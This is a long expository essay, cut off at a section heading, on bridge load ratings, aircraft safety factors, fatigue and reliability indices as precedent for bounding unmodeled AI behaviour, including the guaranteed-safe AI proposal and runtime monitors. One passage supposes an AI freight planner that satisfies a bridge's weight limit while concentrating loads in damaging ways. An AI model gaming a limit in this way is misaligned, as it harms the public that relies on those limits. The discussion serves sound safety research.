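# Operating envelopes and safety factors as engineering precedent for bounding unmodeled behavior

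## Keeping a system safe without knowing every way it can fail

An operating envelope is the permitted range of operating conditions for a machine or structure, such as the speeds at which an aircraft may fly, the pressures and temperatures at which a reactor may run, or the weight of the heaviest truck that may cross a bridge. A safety factor is a number greater than one by which engineers multiply the worst load they expect, so that what they build can carry more than that load. Engineers use both because they never have a full list of the ways a thing can fail. Steel corrodes in places nobody inspects, loads occur in combinations nobody calculated, and the calculations themselves contain mistakes. Keeping a few measurable quantities well away from dangerous values protects against the failures engineers have analyzed and, to an extent they dispute, some they have not.

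Some AI safety researchers want comparable protection for AI systems, whose possible failures are much harder to list. Whether the engineering practice carries over depends on why it works, and the example of a road bridge shows most of the reasons.

### A bridge with a weight limit

Owners of public road bridges in the United States must rate each bridge for its safe load capacity under eCFR's *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations). eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions* defines a load rating as an analysis that uses the bridge's plans, along with measurements and other information from an inspection. The analysis gives the weight the bridge can carry. In an example from FHWA, the Federal Highway Administration, the legal weight of a semi-trailer truck is 36 tons, and a county bridge can carry 38 tons on a regular basis and 64 tons at most.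 Dividing these capacities by the legal weight gives rating factors of 1.06 and 1.78. If the factor for the maximum falls below 1, the owner must restrict truck weights, often with a sign, which must go up within 30 days of the rating. A bridge that cannot carry 3 tons must close.

The weight of the truck is the limited variable, the coarse, measurable quantity on which the engineer sets a limit. The operating envelope is all the weights up to the number on the sign, so it has a single dimension. The margin is the distance between a permitted weight and the weight at which the engineer expects the bridge to fail. The 64 tons in the example is the operating rating, which the regulations define as the maximum *permissible* load, not the failure weight. They warn only that unlimited traffic at that level may shorten the bridge's life. The driver can stay within the limit without knowing any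 of this, by comparing the number on the sign with the weight of her truck.

The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh had a posted limit of 26 tons when it fell about 100 feet into a park in January 2022, with a bus and four cars on it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024) traced the collapse to a steel tie plate on one leg. Clogged drains had let water and debris collect at the bottom of the legs, and much of the steel there had rusted away. A load rating should reflect a bridge's condition as well as its plans, but the 2014 rating used the wrong asphalt thickness and the wrong factor for estimating how much compression the legs could bear, and it did not properly account for the local loss of steel. The investigators found that correcting these three errors would have produced a rating that required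 the city to close the bridge.

The bridge's designers had allowed for 3 inches of asphalt, but after the collapse NTSB investigators measured between 4.75 and 6.625 inches. In their computer model, an uncorroded bridge with double the asphalt could still carry the vehicles that were on it that morning. The safety margin was large enough for the extra asphalt, but rust had reduced the strength that provided that margin.

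For that rating, the local rusting of the leg was an unmodeled mechanism, meaning a route to failure that the safety analysis did not represent. The term covers mechanisms that engineers understand well but left out of the analysis, such as rust in this case, and mechanisms that no engineer has encountered yet.

A weight limit also can't prevent some kinds of failure. A river can wash away the bed around a bridge pier, a process engineers call scour, whether or not trucks cross. Federal rules therefore require owners to assess every bridge over water separately for scour. If a foundation is unstable or its depth is unknown, the owner must also write a plan with a schedule for repairs, countermeasures or monitoring.

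### Modeling, bounding and testing

Engineers can deal with a failure mechanism by modeling it, by bounding it or by testing for it.

Modeling a mechanism means writing down how it works and calculating that it will not cause failure in the permitted conditions. This is the most informative option, since a good theory of bending also applies to bridges nobody has built yet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites a record in which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. Better steel and regular inspection presumably explain part of the improvement. The weakness of this approach is that a calculation covers only the mechanisms somebody thought to include.

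Limiting a quantity can prevent failures that nobody has described, provided those failures depend on that quantity. If cracks, buckling and loose bolts become dangerous only under heavy load, a cap on load guards against all of them, and against any unknown failure that also needs heavy load. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call the resulting safe regions "viability domains", and in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) they compare the approach to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. A runtime monitor, which is a simple mechanism separate from the main controller, can enforce these limits using approximate, external measurements, overriding the controller before it crosses one. The engineer doesn't need to know the failure mechanism but must know that the harm depends on the limited variable, which is not true of scour. She must also place the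 limit well short of any cliff edge, a point at which a small change in conditions causes a large jump in damage.

Testing a system under real or simulated conditions can reveal failure mechanisms that nobody had imagined. Service experience, the record of how similar designs have behaved in use, is in effect a very long test. But a test is informative only about conditions like its own. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that averaged three failures per million miles would still have about a 5% chance of driving a million without one. The estimate also no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and start to behave more aggressively around them. The record for AI models is discouraging, since OpenAI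 spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release and users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

In practice, weight limits, inspections, and safety margins depend on each other. Engineers calculate a bridge's posted weight limit from a model, correct the model using inspections, and rely on the safety margin to cover whatever the model and the inspections miss.

### Three practices built on limits

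The structural safety factor is the oldest of the practices relevant here. Engineers multiply the largest load they expect in service (the limit load) by the safety factor, usually 1.5 for airplanes. The structure must carry the resulting ultimate load without breaking. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which should by calculation resist twice the greatest load it will meet. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* dates the first explicit factors to the 1860s and lists "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" among the things they compensate for. *Philosophies of Structural Safety and Reliability* (Raizer and Elishakoff, 2022) quotes a narrower account by Doorn and Hansson, in which a factor typically protects against one particular mechanism. Both accounts can be true of the same beam, because metal added to resist bending can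 also help against rust, though nobody chose the amount for that purpose.

An aircraft's flight envelope is a set of limits on its speed and on how hard the pilot may maneuver. Engineers draw it as a diagram of speed against load. Above the top speed, the aircraft may fail in several ways. One is flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can break the structure very quickly. A pilot who stays below the limit marked on the airspeed indicator does not need to understand flutter, but the designers who set that limit made assumptions about how pilots move the controls.

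Nuclear plants run under limits written into their licenses. A safety limit is a bound on a process variable, such as pressure, that protects a barrier against the release of radioactive material, and operators must shut the plant down if the variable crosses it. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest equipment capability or performance with which the plant may keep running, such as a minimum number of working emergency pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the protection system works from pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow, without detailed sensing of the core. It also helps that a reactor has a safe state that operators can bring it to and hold it in, while an aircraft in flight has no comparable state.

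### The guaranteed-safe proposal for AI

Operating envelopes and safety factors appeal to AI researchers because they might give protection without requiring detailed knowledge of the system. AI researchers have few models in the engineer's sense, and nobody has anything for a large neural network comparable to a bridge's drawings. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the remaining methods, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior), deliver "very low confidence".

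Guaranteed safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would require the system to reject sequences usable for making pathogens.

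The definition also includes a condition on the world model, which should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them. Overapproximating means letting the model contain more possibilities than the world does, as a bridge engineer does when she assumes that every truck weighs the legal maximum. For human behavior, which nobody can predict in detail, the paper suggests listing a set of things a person might do, such as a pedestrian stepping in any direction, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each of them.

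Let *R* be the set of outcomes that can really happen, *M* the set that the world model allows, and *A* the set that the specification accepts. The verifier shows that *M* lies inside *A*. If *R* also lies inside *M*, then *R* lies inside *A* and the system is safe. But the verifier works only with *M* and *A*, so it cannot show that *R* lies inside *M*, and an unmodeled mechanism can produce outcomes in *R* that are missing from *M*. Dalrymple and colleagues would quantify this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The value chosen for ε still has to be justified.

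They do not ask for a complete model of the world. They write that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and that a single system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a loose model of the people around it. The proposal is therefore similar to a bridge's weight limit, which also rests on a world model. That model is extremely coarse and treats a truck as little more than a weight on a few axles, but the limit works as long as real trucks fit the description.

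Critics object that the world may be too complex for any adequate model. One of the paper's replies is that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This seems weak, because a harmful plan needs correct predictions along only one path, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant path. An accurate model inside an AI system is also of little use to people who cannot read it. The paper's better reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them.

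Researchers have made early progress on the components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to learned models with measurable abstraction error, so researchers can estimate how far the simplified model departs from the system it describes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to act on, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into a programme along these lines. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first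 AI* (2025) describes one of the programme's projects, on using AI to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators have so far not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps and find only three of them in the guaranteed-safe proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. The missing steps include searching for hazards and checking that the requirements cover every hazard found. By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed. The failures came from incomplete requirements, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the makers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If they are right, proof is strongest at the step aviation already does well, and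 the hard part is still deciding what belongs in the model.

A bridge's weight limit can be posted as a single number because state law fixes the legal truck configurations and the rating engineer works through the loading patterns those trucks produce. FHWA notes that agencies "rely on driver compliance" at some 60,000 weight-restricted bridges, and drivers who comply are not searching for the most damaging load within the posted limit. Suppose an AI system with a freight target chose the vehicles and the timetable, with gross weight as its only constraint. It might put the whole load on one short group of axles, or send trucks across nose to tail, and every truck would still obey the sign. It could do this without intending to damage the bridge, if it had a reason to prefer those arrangements and was able to find them. Engineers set their limits for known kinds of designs and operators,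 so it is unclear whether those limits still bound the harm when an AI chooses the action.

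## The structural safety factor and what it covers

Engineers disagree about how much uncertainty the safety factor covers, although it has a reputation for covering everything they do not know. Working through the numbers for one part makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### One part in numbers

Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* defines an aircraft's limit load as the largest load expected on any airplane of the type during its lifetime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* rule, last amended in 1970, sets a factor of 1.5 for transport airplanes.

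Suppose engineers expect a metal fitting in a wing to carry at most 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. That is its limit load. Multiplying by 1.5 gives an ultimate load of 150 kN, which the fitting must carry without breaking. The engineers then work out, by calculation and usually some testing, that the fitting would break at 165 kN. The strength left over after the factor is the margin of safety:

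margin of safety = strength ÷ (limit load × safety factor) − 1 = 165 ÷ 150 − 1 = 0.10, or 10 percent

A fitting with a margin of safety of zero still passes, because breaking at exactly 150 kN meets the requirement. In the plainer sense of margin, the distance from the permitted load to the breaking load, the example fitting has 65 kN. Even engineers use these terms inconsistently. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) point out in *White Paper on Factors of Safety* that many textbooks outside aerospace define the safety factor as the strength divided by the limit load. By that definition, the example fitting has a safety factor of 1.65 and a margin of safety of 65 percent.

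The 165 kN figure is itself cautious, because engineers test many samples of an alloy and use a strength that nearly all of them exceed. They use a stricter value where a single part carries the whole load. The structure also may not bend permanently in any harmful way at the limit load. An airplane that has stayed within its limit load can therefore keep flying, but one that may have exceeded it and deformed needs an inspection first.

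The load on a part does not always rise in proportion to the severity of the maneuver. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history written for the US Air Force, repeat a 1954 warning against assuming that the factor always leaves an airplane 50 percent stronger than its limit maneuver requires. The airflow changes as the maneuver gets harder, so some parts reach their design load sooner than they would if the load rose proportionally.

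### How aviation arrived at 1.5

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his own weight. By the 1920s American designers gave each type of airplane a single load to survive, expressed in g, or multiples of the airplane's weight. They assumed a safety factor of about 2.0 because they expected pilots normally to reach half the design load or less, though no rule held pilots to that limit. In flight tests in 1924, James Doolittle pulled 7.8 g in an Army fighter designed for 8.5 g, a real factor of about 1.1. The Army then raised the design load for fighters to 12 g, and in tests reported in 1930 another fighter reached 9 g, a real factor of 1.33.

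The 1930 tests also measured loads on the tail, which came to about two-thirds of the design loads. One group of engineers assumed that the factor should be 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another group, working for the Army's Air Corps, assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the measurements fitted it. Neither group had the data to show which factor was right. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, say that nobody could substantiate 1.5 statistically at the time.

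The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930 for tail loads only, and made it a general requirement in a March 1934 revision of its design handbook. Engineers based the factor on existing airplanes, and their main argument was that these were already flying to two-thirds or more of their ultimate load without structural trouble. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification, later said the number came from an opinion about what service flying was like. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, thought the two-thirds ratio was significant mainly because it imposed no penalty on existing airplanes.

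According to a popular story, the 1.5 factor came instead from the properties of aluminum. Raju and colleagues repeat it, writing that 17ST, the common alloy of the day, broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. But Muller and Schmid give the alloy's actual figures as 55,000 and 32,000 pounds per square inch, which would have produced a factor of 1.7. A newer alloy did have a ratio near 1.5, but the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails. Muller and Schmid's Air Force history is more convincing on this point.

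Other countries used different factors. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, reports that German factors varied between 1.8 and 2.0, and that Britain kept 2.0 until at least 1936. Montagnon (1944) was still arguing there for 1.5 throughout. Ebner also compared the loads that American and German airplanes had to survive, to see whether the lower American factor made them less safe. For very heavy aircraft, the American rules required 3.75 g (a limit load of 2.5 g times 1.5), while the German rules required 3.6 g (2.0 g times 1.8). The American airplane had to be slightly stronger despite the smaller factor, because its limit load was higher. A safety factor is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the limit load is also given.

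### What the factor is meant to cover

Zipay, Modlin and Larsen wrote *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* because they kept meeting engineers at NASA and elsewhere who misunderstood the factor. In their view, it covers three things.

The first thing the safety factor covers is a load in service greater than the limit load, such as a gust in a thunderstorm. The second is the extra bending that such a load causes, since a wing or tail surface bent beyond its certified shape can be damaged before it breaks. The third is the difference between a part's thickness in the analysis and its actual thickness. A vehicle like the Space Shuttle has tens of thousands of parts, so analysts simplify, and the Shuttle's rules allowed them to assume a thickness up to 1.10 times the minimum on the drawing for parts where strength was critical. If a fitting has a calculated strength of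 exactly 150 kN on that assumption but is made at the minimum thickness, it would carry about 136 kN in simple tension. That is below the ultimate load but still well above the limit load.

They also list four things that the factor does not cover: errors in the structural analysis, poor design, scatter in material strength, and manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes, wrong fasteners or missing components. They note that the factor is older than digital computers, so nobody can have set part of it aside for errors in computer models. Scatter in material strength is excluded because the cautious strength values taken from test samples already account for it. If the extra strength happens to save an airplane with a misdrilled hole, they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

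Most engineers who have written about the factor describe it much more broadly. Ebner says it covers inaccuracies in loads, calculated stresses, material properties and dimensions, including wear and corrosion. The Air Corps engineers who favored 1.5 in the early 1930s thought of it as an allowance for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and poor knowledge of loads. In 1939, the head of the Air Corps structures branch was thinking of lowering the factor. He changed his mind after hearing an explanation that linked it to "the many uncertainties in airplane design", beginning with fatigue, and credited it with some protection against shell fire.

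Raju and colleagues, writing for NASA's engineering and safety center, give nearly the opposite account from the Zipay paper. They say the factor covers uncertainty in the analysis and is *not* designed to account for uncertainty in external loads. Larsen, who co-wrote the Zipay paper, also wrote with Raju that designers use the factor "to account for uncertainties and unknowns". Muller and Schmid reviewed proposals to replace the factor with a calculated probability of failure and concluded that 1.5 is partly rational and partly arbitrary, since nobody knows exactly which variations it protects against.

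Much of this disagreement is about which problems the factor should be reserved for. Added strength helps whatever the designer meant it for, as with the beam whose extra metal also helps against rust, but every problem draws on the same reserve. Suppose a storm puts 140 kN on the fitting that should break at 165 kN. If a misdrilled hole has reduced its strength by 10 percent, it breaks at about 149 kN and still survives the storm. If the stress analysis was also 10 percent too optimistic, it breaks at about 134 kN, and the storm destroys it. Zipay and colleagues reserve the factor mainly for the storm and make analysts and inspectors responsible for their own errors. This seems the safer rule, because an engineer who counts on the factor to absorb sloppy work cannot know how much of it other people have already used.

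The broader view has also led engineers to skip tests. Early in the Shuttle program, the Air Force wanted to modify payloads that had already passed tests to ultimate load. Engineers agreed that they could approve those modifications by calculation alone, using a factor of 2.0. Payload designers then began using the same factor for structures that nobody had tested, and it became an unofficial rule. Zipay and colleagues reject this rule because a high factor cannot make up for a misunderstanding of how load travels through a structure. The requirements for NASA's later Constellation program stated that no "analysis-only" factor exists.

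The factor of 1.4 that NASA uses for spacecraft has a similar history. Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20, a planned space plane, and paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA's programs later accepted 1.4 with a factor of only 1.0 for deformation. To make up for the smaller factor, engineers controlled the loads more tightly, with steering updates on the day of launch and restrictions on how the vehicle could fly on entry. They wanted to save weight, though the saving was modest. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 cuts an aircraft's structural weight by about 4 percent, and lowering it to 1.25 cuts the weight by about 10 percent.

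### Aircraft beyond limit load

Loads beyond the limit are rare but do occur. Zipay and colleagues give a partial list of seven airliners lost after exceeding limit load between 1963 and 1991. Six met violent weather, including a Boeing 707 that hit a gust far above the design limit over Gotemba City, Japan, in 1966 and a Fokker F28 that flew into a tornado in 1981. The seventh was a Boeing 767 whose thrust reverser accidentally deployed in flight over Thailand in 1991. A longer list would include American Airlines Flight 587, whose tail fin broke off in 2001 after the pilot's repeated rudder movements.

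They compare these losses with three aircraft that survived. In 1963 a DC-8 lost an engine in a dive but landed. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, rolled over completely twice, and landed with serious damage but no deaths. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP dropped about 30,000 feet over the Pacific and experienced forces of up to 5 g.

The 747 is odd evidence for the factor. If its limit load was the 2.5 g that Ebner gives for heavy American transports, its ultimate load was 3.75 g, and the airplane survived more than that. Its parts may have had positive margins of safety, or it may have been lightly loaded, which would have put less force on its wings at the same g. Modlin and Zipay also list United Airlines Flight 811, a 747 that landed in 1989 after a cargo door blew out and nine passengers died. That accident began with a failed door, so it is hard to count as evidence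 for a factor meant for external loads. The lists show that the reserve sometimes gets used, but they are too selective to show how often the 1.5 factor prevents a structural failure.

The first Shuttle flight, in 1981, is a clearer example of protection against an unmodeled mechanism. The pressure wave from igniting the solid rocket boosters had a higher frequency than engineers expected. It matched one of the orbiter's natural bending frequencies, so the structure shook harder than they had designed for. Inspectors found a buckled strut after landing, but the crew was unharmed. Engineers added water to damp the pressure wave on later flights. They had not modeled this mechanism, but it acted on the structure as extra load, which the safety factor is meant to cover. But a mechanism driven by the structure's own motion, like the one that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, can keep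 adding load until the reserve runs out.

### The B-47 and metal fatigue

The US Air Force relied heavily on the B-47 jet bomber in the 1950s, and manufacturers built 2,041 of them. According to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, an engineering handbook chapter, nobody predicted how many hours the airplane could fly. Its designers meant it to bomb from high altitude, but in the second half of 1957 crews began flying it extensively at low altitude, often below 1,000 feet, where turbulence is worse, and practicing a steep pull-up that tossed the bomb toward its target. The airplane's weight had also grown from 125,000 to 206,700 pounds over successive versions.

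On March 13, 1958, two B-47s broke up in flight in separate accidents. In both, the lower wing skin failed first. One airplane had flown 2,070 hours and the other 2,418. Three more B-47s, which had flown between 1,129 and 1,419 hours, were lost while investigators were still at work.

The Air Force's answer was to test for fatigue, in which repeated loading starts and lengthens cracks in metal even if every load is well below the limit. The safety factor check compares one worst load with the strength of a new part and does not account for the number of flights. As Muller and Schmid write, a static factor "will not provide for time varying effects". The 165 kN fitting must lose 39 percent of its strength before the limit load of 100 kN can break it, so the factor delays failure, but the calculation does not show for how long. If cracks reduce its strength to 90 kN, a load of 95 kN breaks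 it, even though the pilot has not exceeded any limit.

A larger factor would have helped somewhat, because thicker metal works at lower stress and cracks more slowly. New, stronger alloys can undo that benefit, because engineers can use them to make a part thinner with the same safety factor, which raises its everyday stress. TU Delft's *Design philosophies*, a lecture on aircraft structures, points out that a stronger alloy may also have poor resistance to fatigue.

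Airplanes with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely in the early 1930s, but that experience also had little bearing on a jet bomber flown hard at low level. Early airplanes had wooden spars, and wood resists fatigue very well for its strength and is not sensitive to notches. The first aluminum airplanes did well too, which AFGROW attributes partly to designers being conservative with a new material. In 1939, the Air Corps named fatigue among the uncertainties that the factor was tied to. Less than twenty years later, the B-47 showed that the factor's protection against fatigue could run out within about 2,000 hours.

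To find the weak points, the Air Force ran three fatigue tests at once, at Boeing, Douglas and a government laboratory in Virginia. After about a month, two of the long beams along the fuselage broke on the airplane at Boeing, and a month later the airplane at Douglas failed in the same place. Engineers repaired both with stronger beams. Then the lower wings failed on all three airplanes, and after further repairs the fuselages cracked so badly that testing stopped in February 1959. The Air Force learned from the results which areas to repair before it released the fleet for full flying. The tests also helped start its Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, which required fatigue tests and a design life in flight hours and landings.

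### Safe life, fail-safe structure and damage tolerance

Engineers first dealt with fatigue through the safe-life approach, in which they estimate how many flights or hours a structure can serve with little chance of its strength dropping below the design value, and replace it before then. The Air Force applied a safety factor to service life by requiring a test airframe to last four lifetimes. Test results varied widely. A main frame in the F-105D fighter failed at less than 20 percent of one lifetime, while the F-104G completed all four lifetimes without major cracking.

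A safe life is only as reliable as the test used to set it. In a fatigue test of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, the fuselage lasted about 16,000 flights, but two Comets later burst at high altitude after roughly 1,000. The test fuselage had first gone through an overload test, which redistributed the stresses around the critical spots favorably and made it last longer than any airplane in service would. When investigators repeated the fatigue test with an airplane taken from service, it failed after 3,000 flights. Even dividing the original result by four would have allowed 4,000 flights, about four times as many as the two lost airplanes flew.

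Fail-safe design gives the load more than one path. Larsen and Raju define a fail-safe structure as one that can lose any single member and still carry the limit load with the rest. After such a failure, the structure must carry only the limit load, not the ultimate load, so the required safety factor drops from 1.5 to 1.0 until the member is repaired. The approach also assumes that the remaining members are sound. If all of them have aged together, one failure can cause the others to fail, a condition engineers call multiple site damage.

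Neither approach ruled out a part that was defective from the start. On December 22, 1969, an F-111 lost a wing on a training flight, and both pilots died. The fracture began at a forging flaw in the steel plate where the wing pivots. Every factory inspection had missed the flaw because it lay close to a reinforcing rib. By the reasoning of Zipay and colleagues, this was a manufacturing mistake, which the safety factor does not cover. Before returning the fleet to service, the Air Force loaded the airframes while they were cold, when steel is more brittle, so that any part with a dangerous flaw would break on the ground.

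The advisory board that investigated the accident recommended an approach that became damage tolerance. Engineers using it assume that every new structure already contains flaws, calculate how fast the cracks will grow, and schedule inspections to find them while the structure can still carry its required loads. Suppose inspectors can first detect a crack after 10,000 flights and it becomes critical at 16,000. Inspecting every 2,000 flights gives them about three chances to find it, so missing it once need not be fatal. Where nobody can reach a part to inspect it, engineers fall back on a safe life.

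The Air Force wrote damage tolerance into its requirements between 1972 and 1974, and it became part of certification requirements in 1978. Damage tolerance did not replace the factor of 1.5, which still governs the strength of the undamaged structure. It added a requirement that maintainers inspect the airplane for damage. In the Aloha Airlines accident, a Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its upper fuselage after fatigue cracks formed at many points along riveted joints that had corroded in warm, humid sea air. Boeing had advised the airline to inspect those joints, but the airline had not done so.

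## Whether a failure probability can replace a safety factor

Two parts with the same safety factor can have very different chances of breaking. The case for replacing the safety factor with a calculated probability of failure starts from this fact.

### The reliability index

No two copies of a part have exactly the same strength, and nobody knows in advance the largest load that a given copy will meet. Suppose strength and load each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so a weak copy is no more likely than a strong one to meet a heavy load. Strength minus load then also follows a normal distribution, and the part breaks if the difference falls below zero. The reliability index, written β, is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and zero:

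β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A table of the normal distribution converts β into a probability of failure.

A cast bracket on an outdoor mast and a machined pin in a factory press might each have a mean load of 100 kN and a mean strength of 150 kN, so the ratio of the means is 1.5 for both. Castings and storms vary a good deal, so the bracket's standard deviations might be 10 percent of the mean for strength and 15 percent for load, which are both 15 kN. Its β is then 50 ÷ 21.2, or about 2.4, and its chance of failing is about 0.9 percent. If the pin's standard deviations are both 5 percent of the mean, they are 7.5 kN for strength and 5 kN for load. Its β is then 50 ÷ 9.0, or about 5.5, and its chance of failing is about 1.5 in 100 million.

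These ratios compare averages, but the aviation factor compares the worst expected load with a cautious strength value, so 0.9 percent is not an estimate for an airplane part. Still, the comparison shows why probability appeals to engineers. To make the bracket as reliable as the pin, they would have to raise its mean strength to about 273 kN. They could lower the pin's mean strength to about 118 kN before it became as likely to fail as the current bracket.

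But the pin's tiny probability depends heavily on the shape of the curves. Engineers often describe yearly maximum winds or floods with a Gumbel distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability than the normal curve. If the loads follow a Gumbel distribution with the same means and standard deviations, the bracket's chance of failing roughly doubles, to 1.7 percent. The pin's rises to about 1 in 100,000, more than 600 times the earlier figure. Engineers rarely have enough measurements of extreme loads to know which curve is right.

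*Safe Design* describes the same problem for materials, where test data often cannot distinguish between two plausible distributions that nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly in the tails. Hansson gives this as a major reason engineers use safety factors even for hazards they would, in theory, prefer to analyze with probabilities.

### Building codes with a target reliability

Most structural codes on land now combine the two methods. According to Larsen and Raju, load and resistance factor design has largely replaced older methods for steel, aluminum, wood and concrete structures, while aerospace engineers still use the conventional safety factor. The newer method began with research by N. S. Streletzki, which the Soviet Union adopted in its building regulations. Engineers using it multiply each kind of load by its own factor and reduce the calculated strength by a resistance factor.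 The structure passes if

resistance factor × calculated strength ≥ sum of (load factor × load)

For an ordinary floor, American rules multiply the building's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6. For a steel member in tension, the resistance factor is 0.90 against permanent stretching and 0.75 against breaking, which usually happens at the bolt holes.

Suppose a steel hanger carries 40 kN of building weight and 60 kN of people and furniture. The factored load is 48 + 96 = 144 kN, so the hanger needs a calculated strength of 160 kN against stretching and 192 kN against breaking. If the building accounts for 80 of the 100 kN, the factored load falls to 128 kN and the required strengths to about 142 kN and 171 kN. The total load is the same, but the hanger can be weaker because engineers can predict the weight of a building more accurately than the weight of the people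 and furniture in it.

The people who write the code calculate probabilities beforehand, by calibration, so the engineer who designs the hanger doesn't calculate any. The code writers estimate the reliability of structures designed under the older rules, choose a target in that range, and adjust the factors until new designs come close to it. Larsen and Raju describe the new designs as about as reliable as the older structures, with less variation from one structure to another. The method also saves material, because the extra strength goes to the members whose behavior is least certain.

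Calibration therefore transfers the judgment in the old safety factors to the new ones, much as the Air Corps took its 1.5 from airplanes that were already flying. It also makes the method less sensitive to the choice of probability distribution. If the code writers use a normal distribution where a Gumbel distribution would be right, their probabilities may be wrong by a factor of hundreds for old and new structures alike, but comparing the two can still be useful as long as the new structures resemble the old ones.

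But the old structures show only that past practice was usually strong enough, not how much of the strength was necessary. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and that because most structures do not collapse, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown.

Some of the reserve comes from the formulas. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project page from the Technical University of Munich, describes "hidden safety", which arises because code writers often simplify their models conservatively. The project aims to reveal this hidden safety as part of finding a better trade-off between material and safety. That seems reasonable, but an engineer who replaces a cautious formula with an accurate computer model and keeps the old factors will build something weaker than the structures that justified those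 factors. The code writers would have to recalibrate the factors.

### Hazards that have no probability

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should fully replace the safety factor, because the safety factor is a statistical distribution of possible ratios of strength to load. A single value such as 1.5 marks only the middle of that distribution, as the bracket and the pin show. The paper also expresses the probability of survival as a function of time in service, so engineers can combine the risk of one overwhelming load with the risk of fatigue. The static factor on the B-47 did not combine these risks.

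Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, consider probabilistic risk assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. They object to using it alone, because in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Their argument depends on three claims: some hazards have no meaningful probability, a calculated failure probability omits those hazards, and a safety factor still gives some protection against them.

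Hansson defends the claim about missing probabilities in *Safe Design* with decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk because she knows the odds. Someone choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty because she does not know the odds and may not know all the possible outcomes. Engineering design involves both. Manufacturers may know how often a valve sticks, but they have no failure rate for a type of failure that nobody has foreseen. For example, they could not have calculated in advance that drivers with better brakes would drive faster or brake later.

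A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can reply that engineers may assign a probability to anything, including their own ignorance. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder writes that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties involved. But he reports that practicing engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it, such as robustness design, which aims to keep local damage from bringing down the whole structure.

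To apply the Bayesian reply to the pin, suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis has missed something serious, and that the pin then has one chance in 10 of failing. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability, several thousand times the calculated 1.5 in 100 million. The total is then almost entirely the product of two guesses, and further work on the strength data would hardly change it. Hansson argues that a calculation can hardly be adjusted for the possibility that it is itself wrong. A Bayesian can make the adjustment, but the number she uses comes from judgment, much as the safety factor does.

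### Whether the factor covers those hazards

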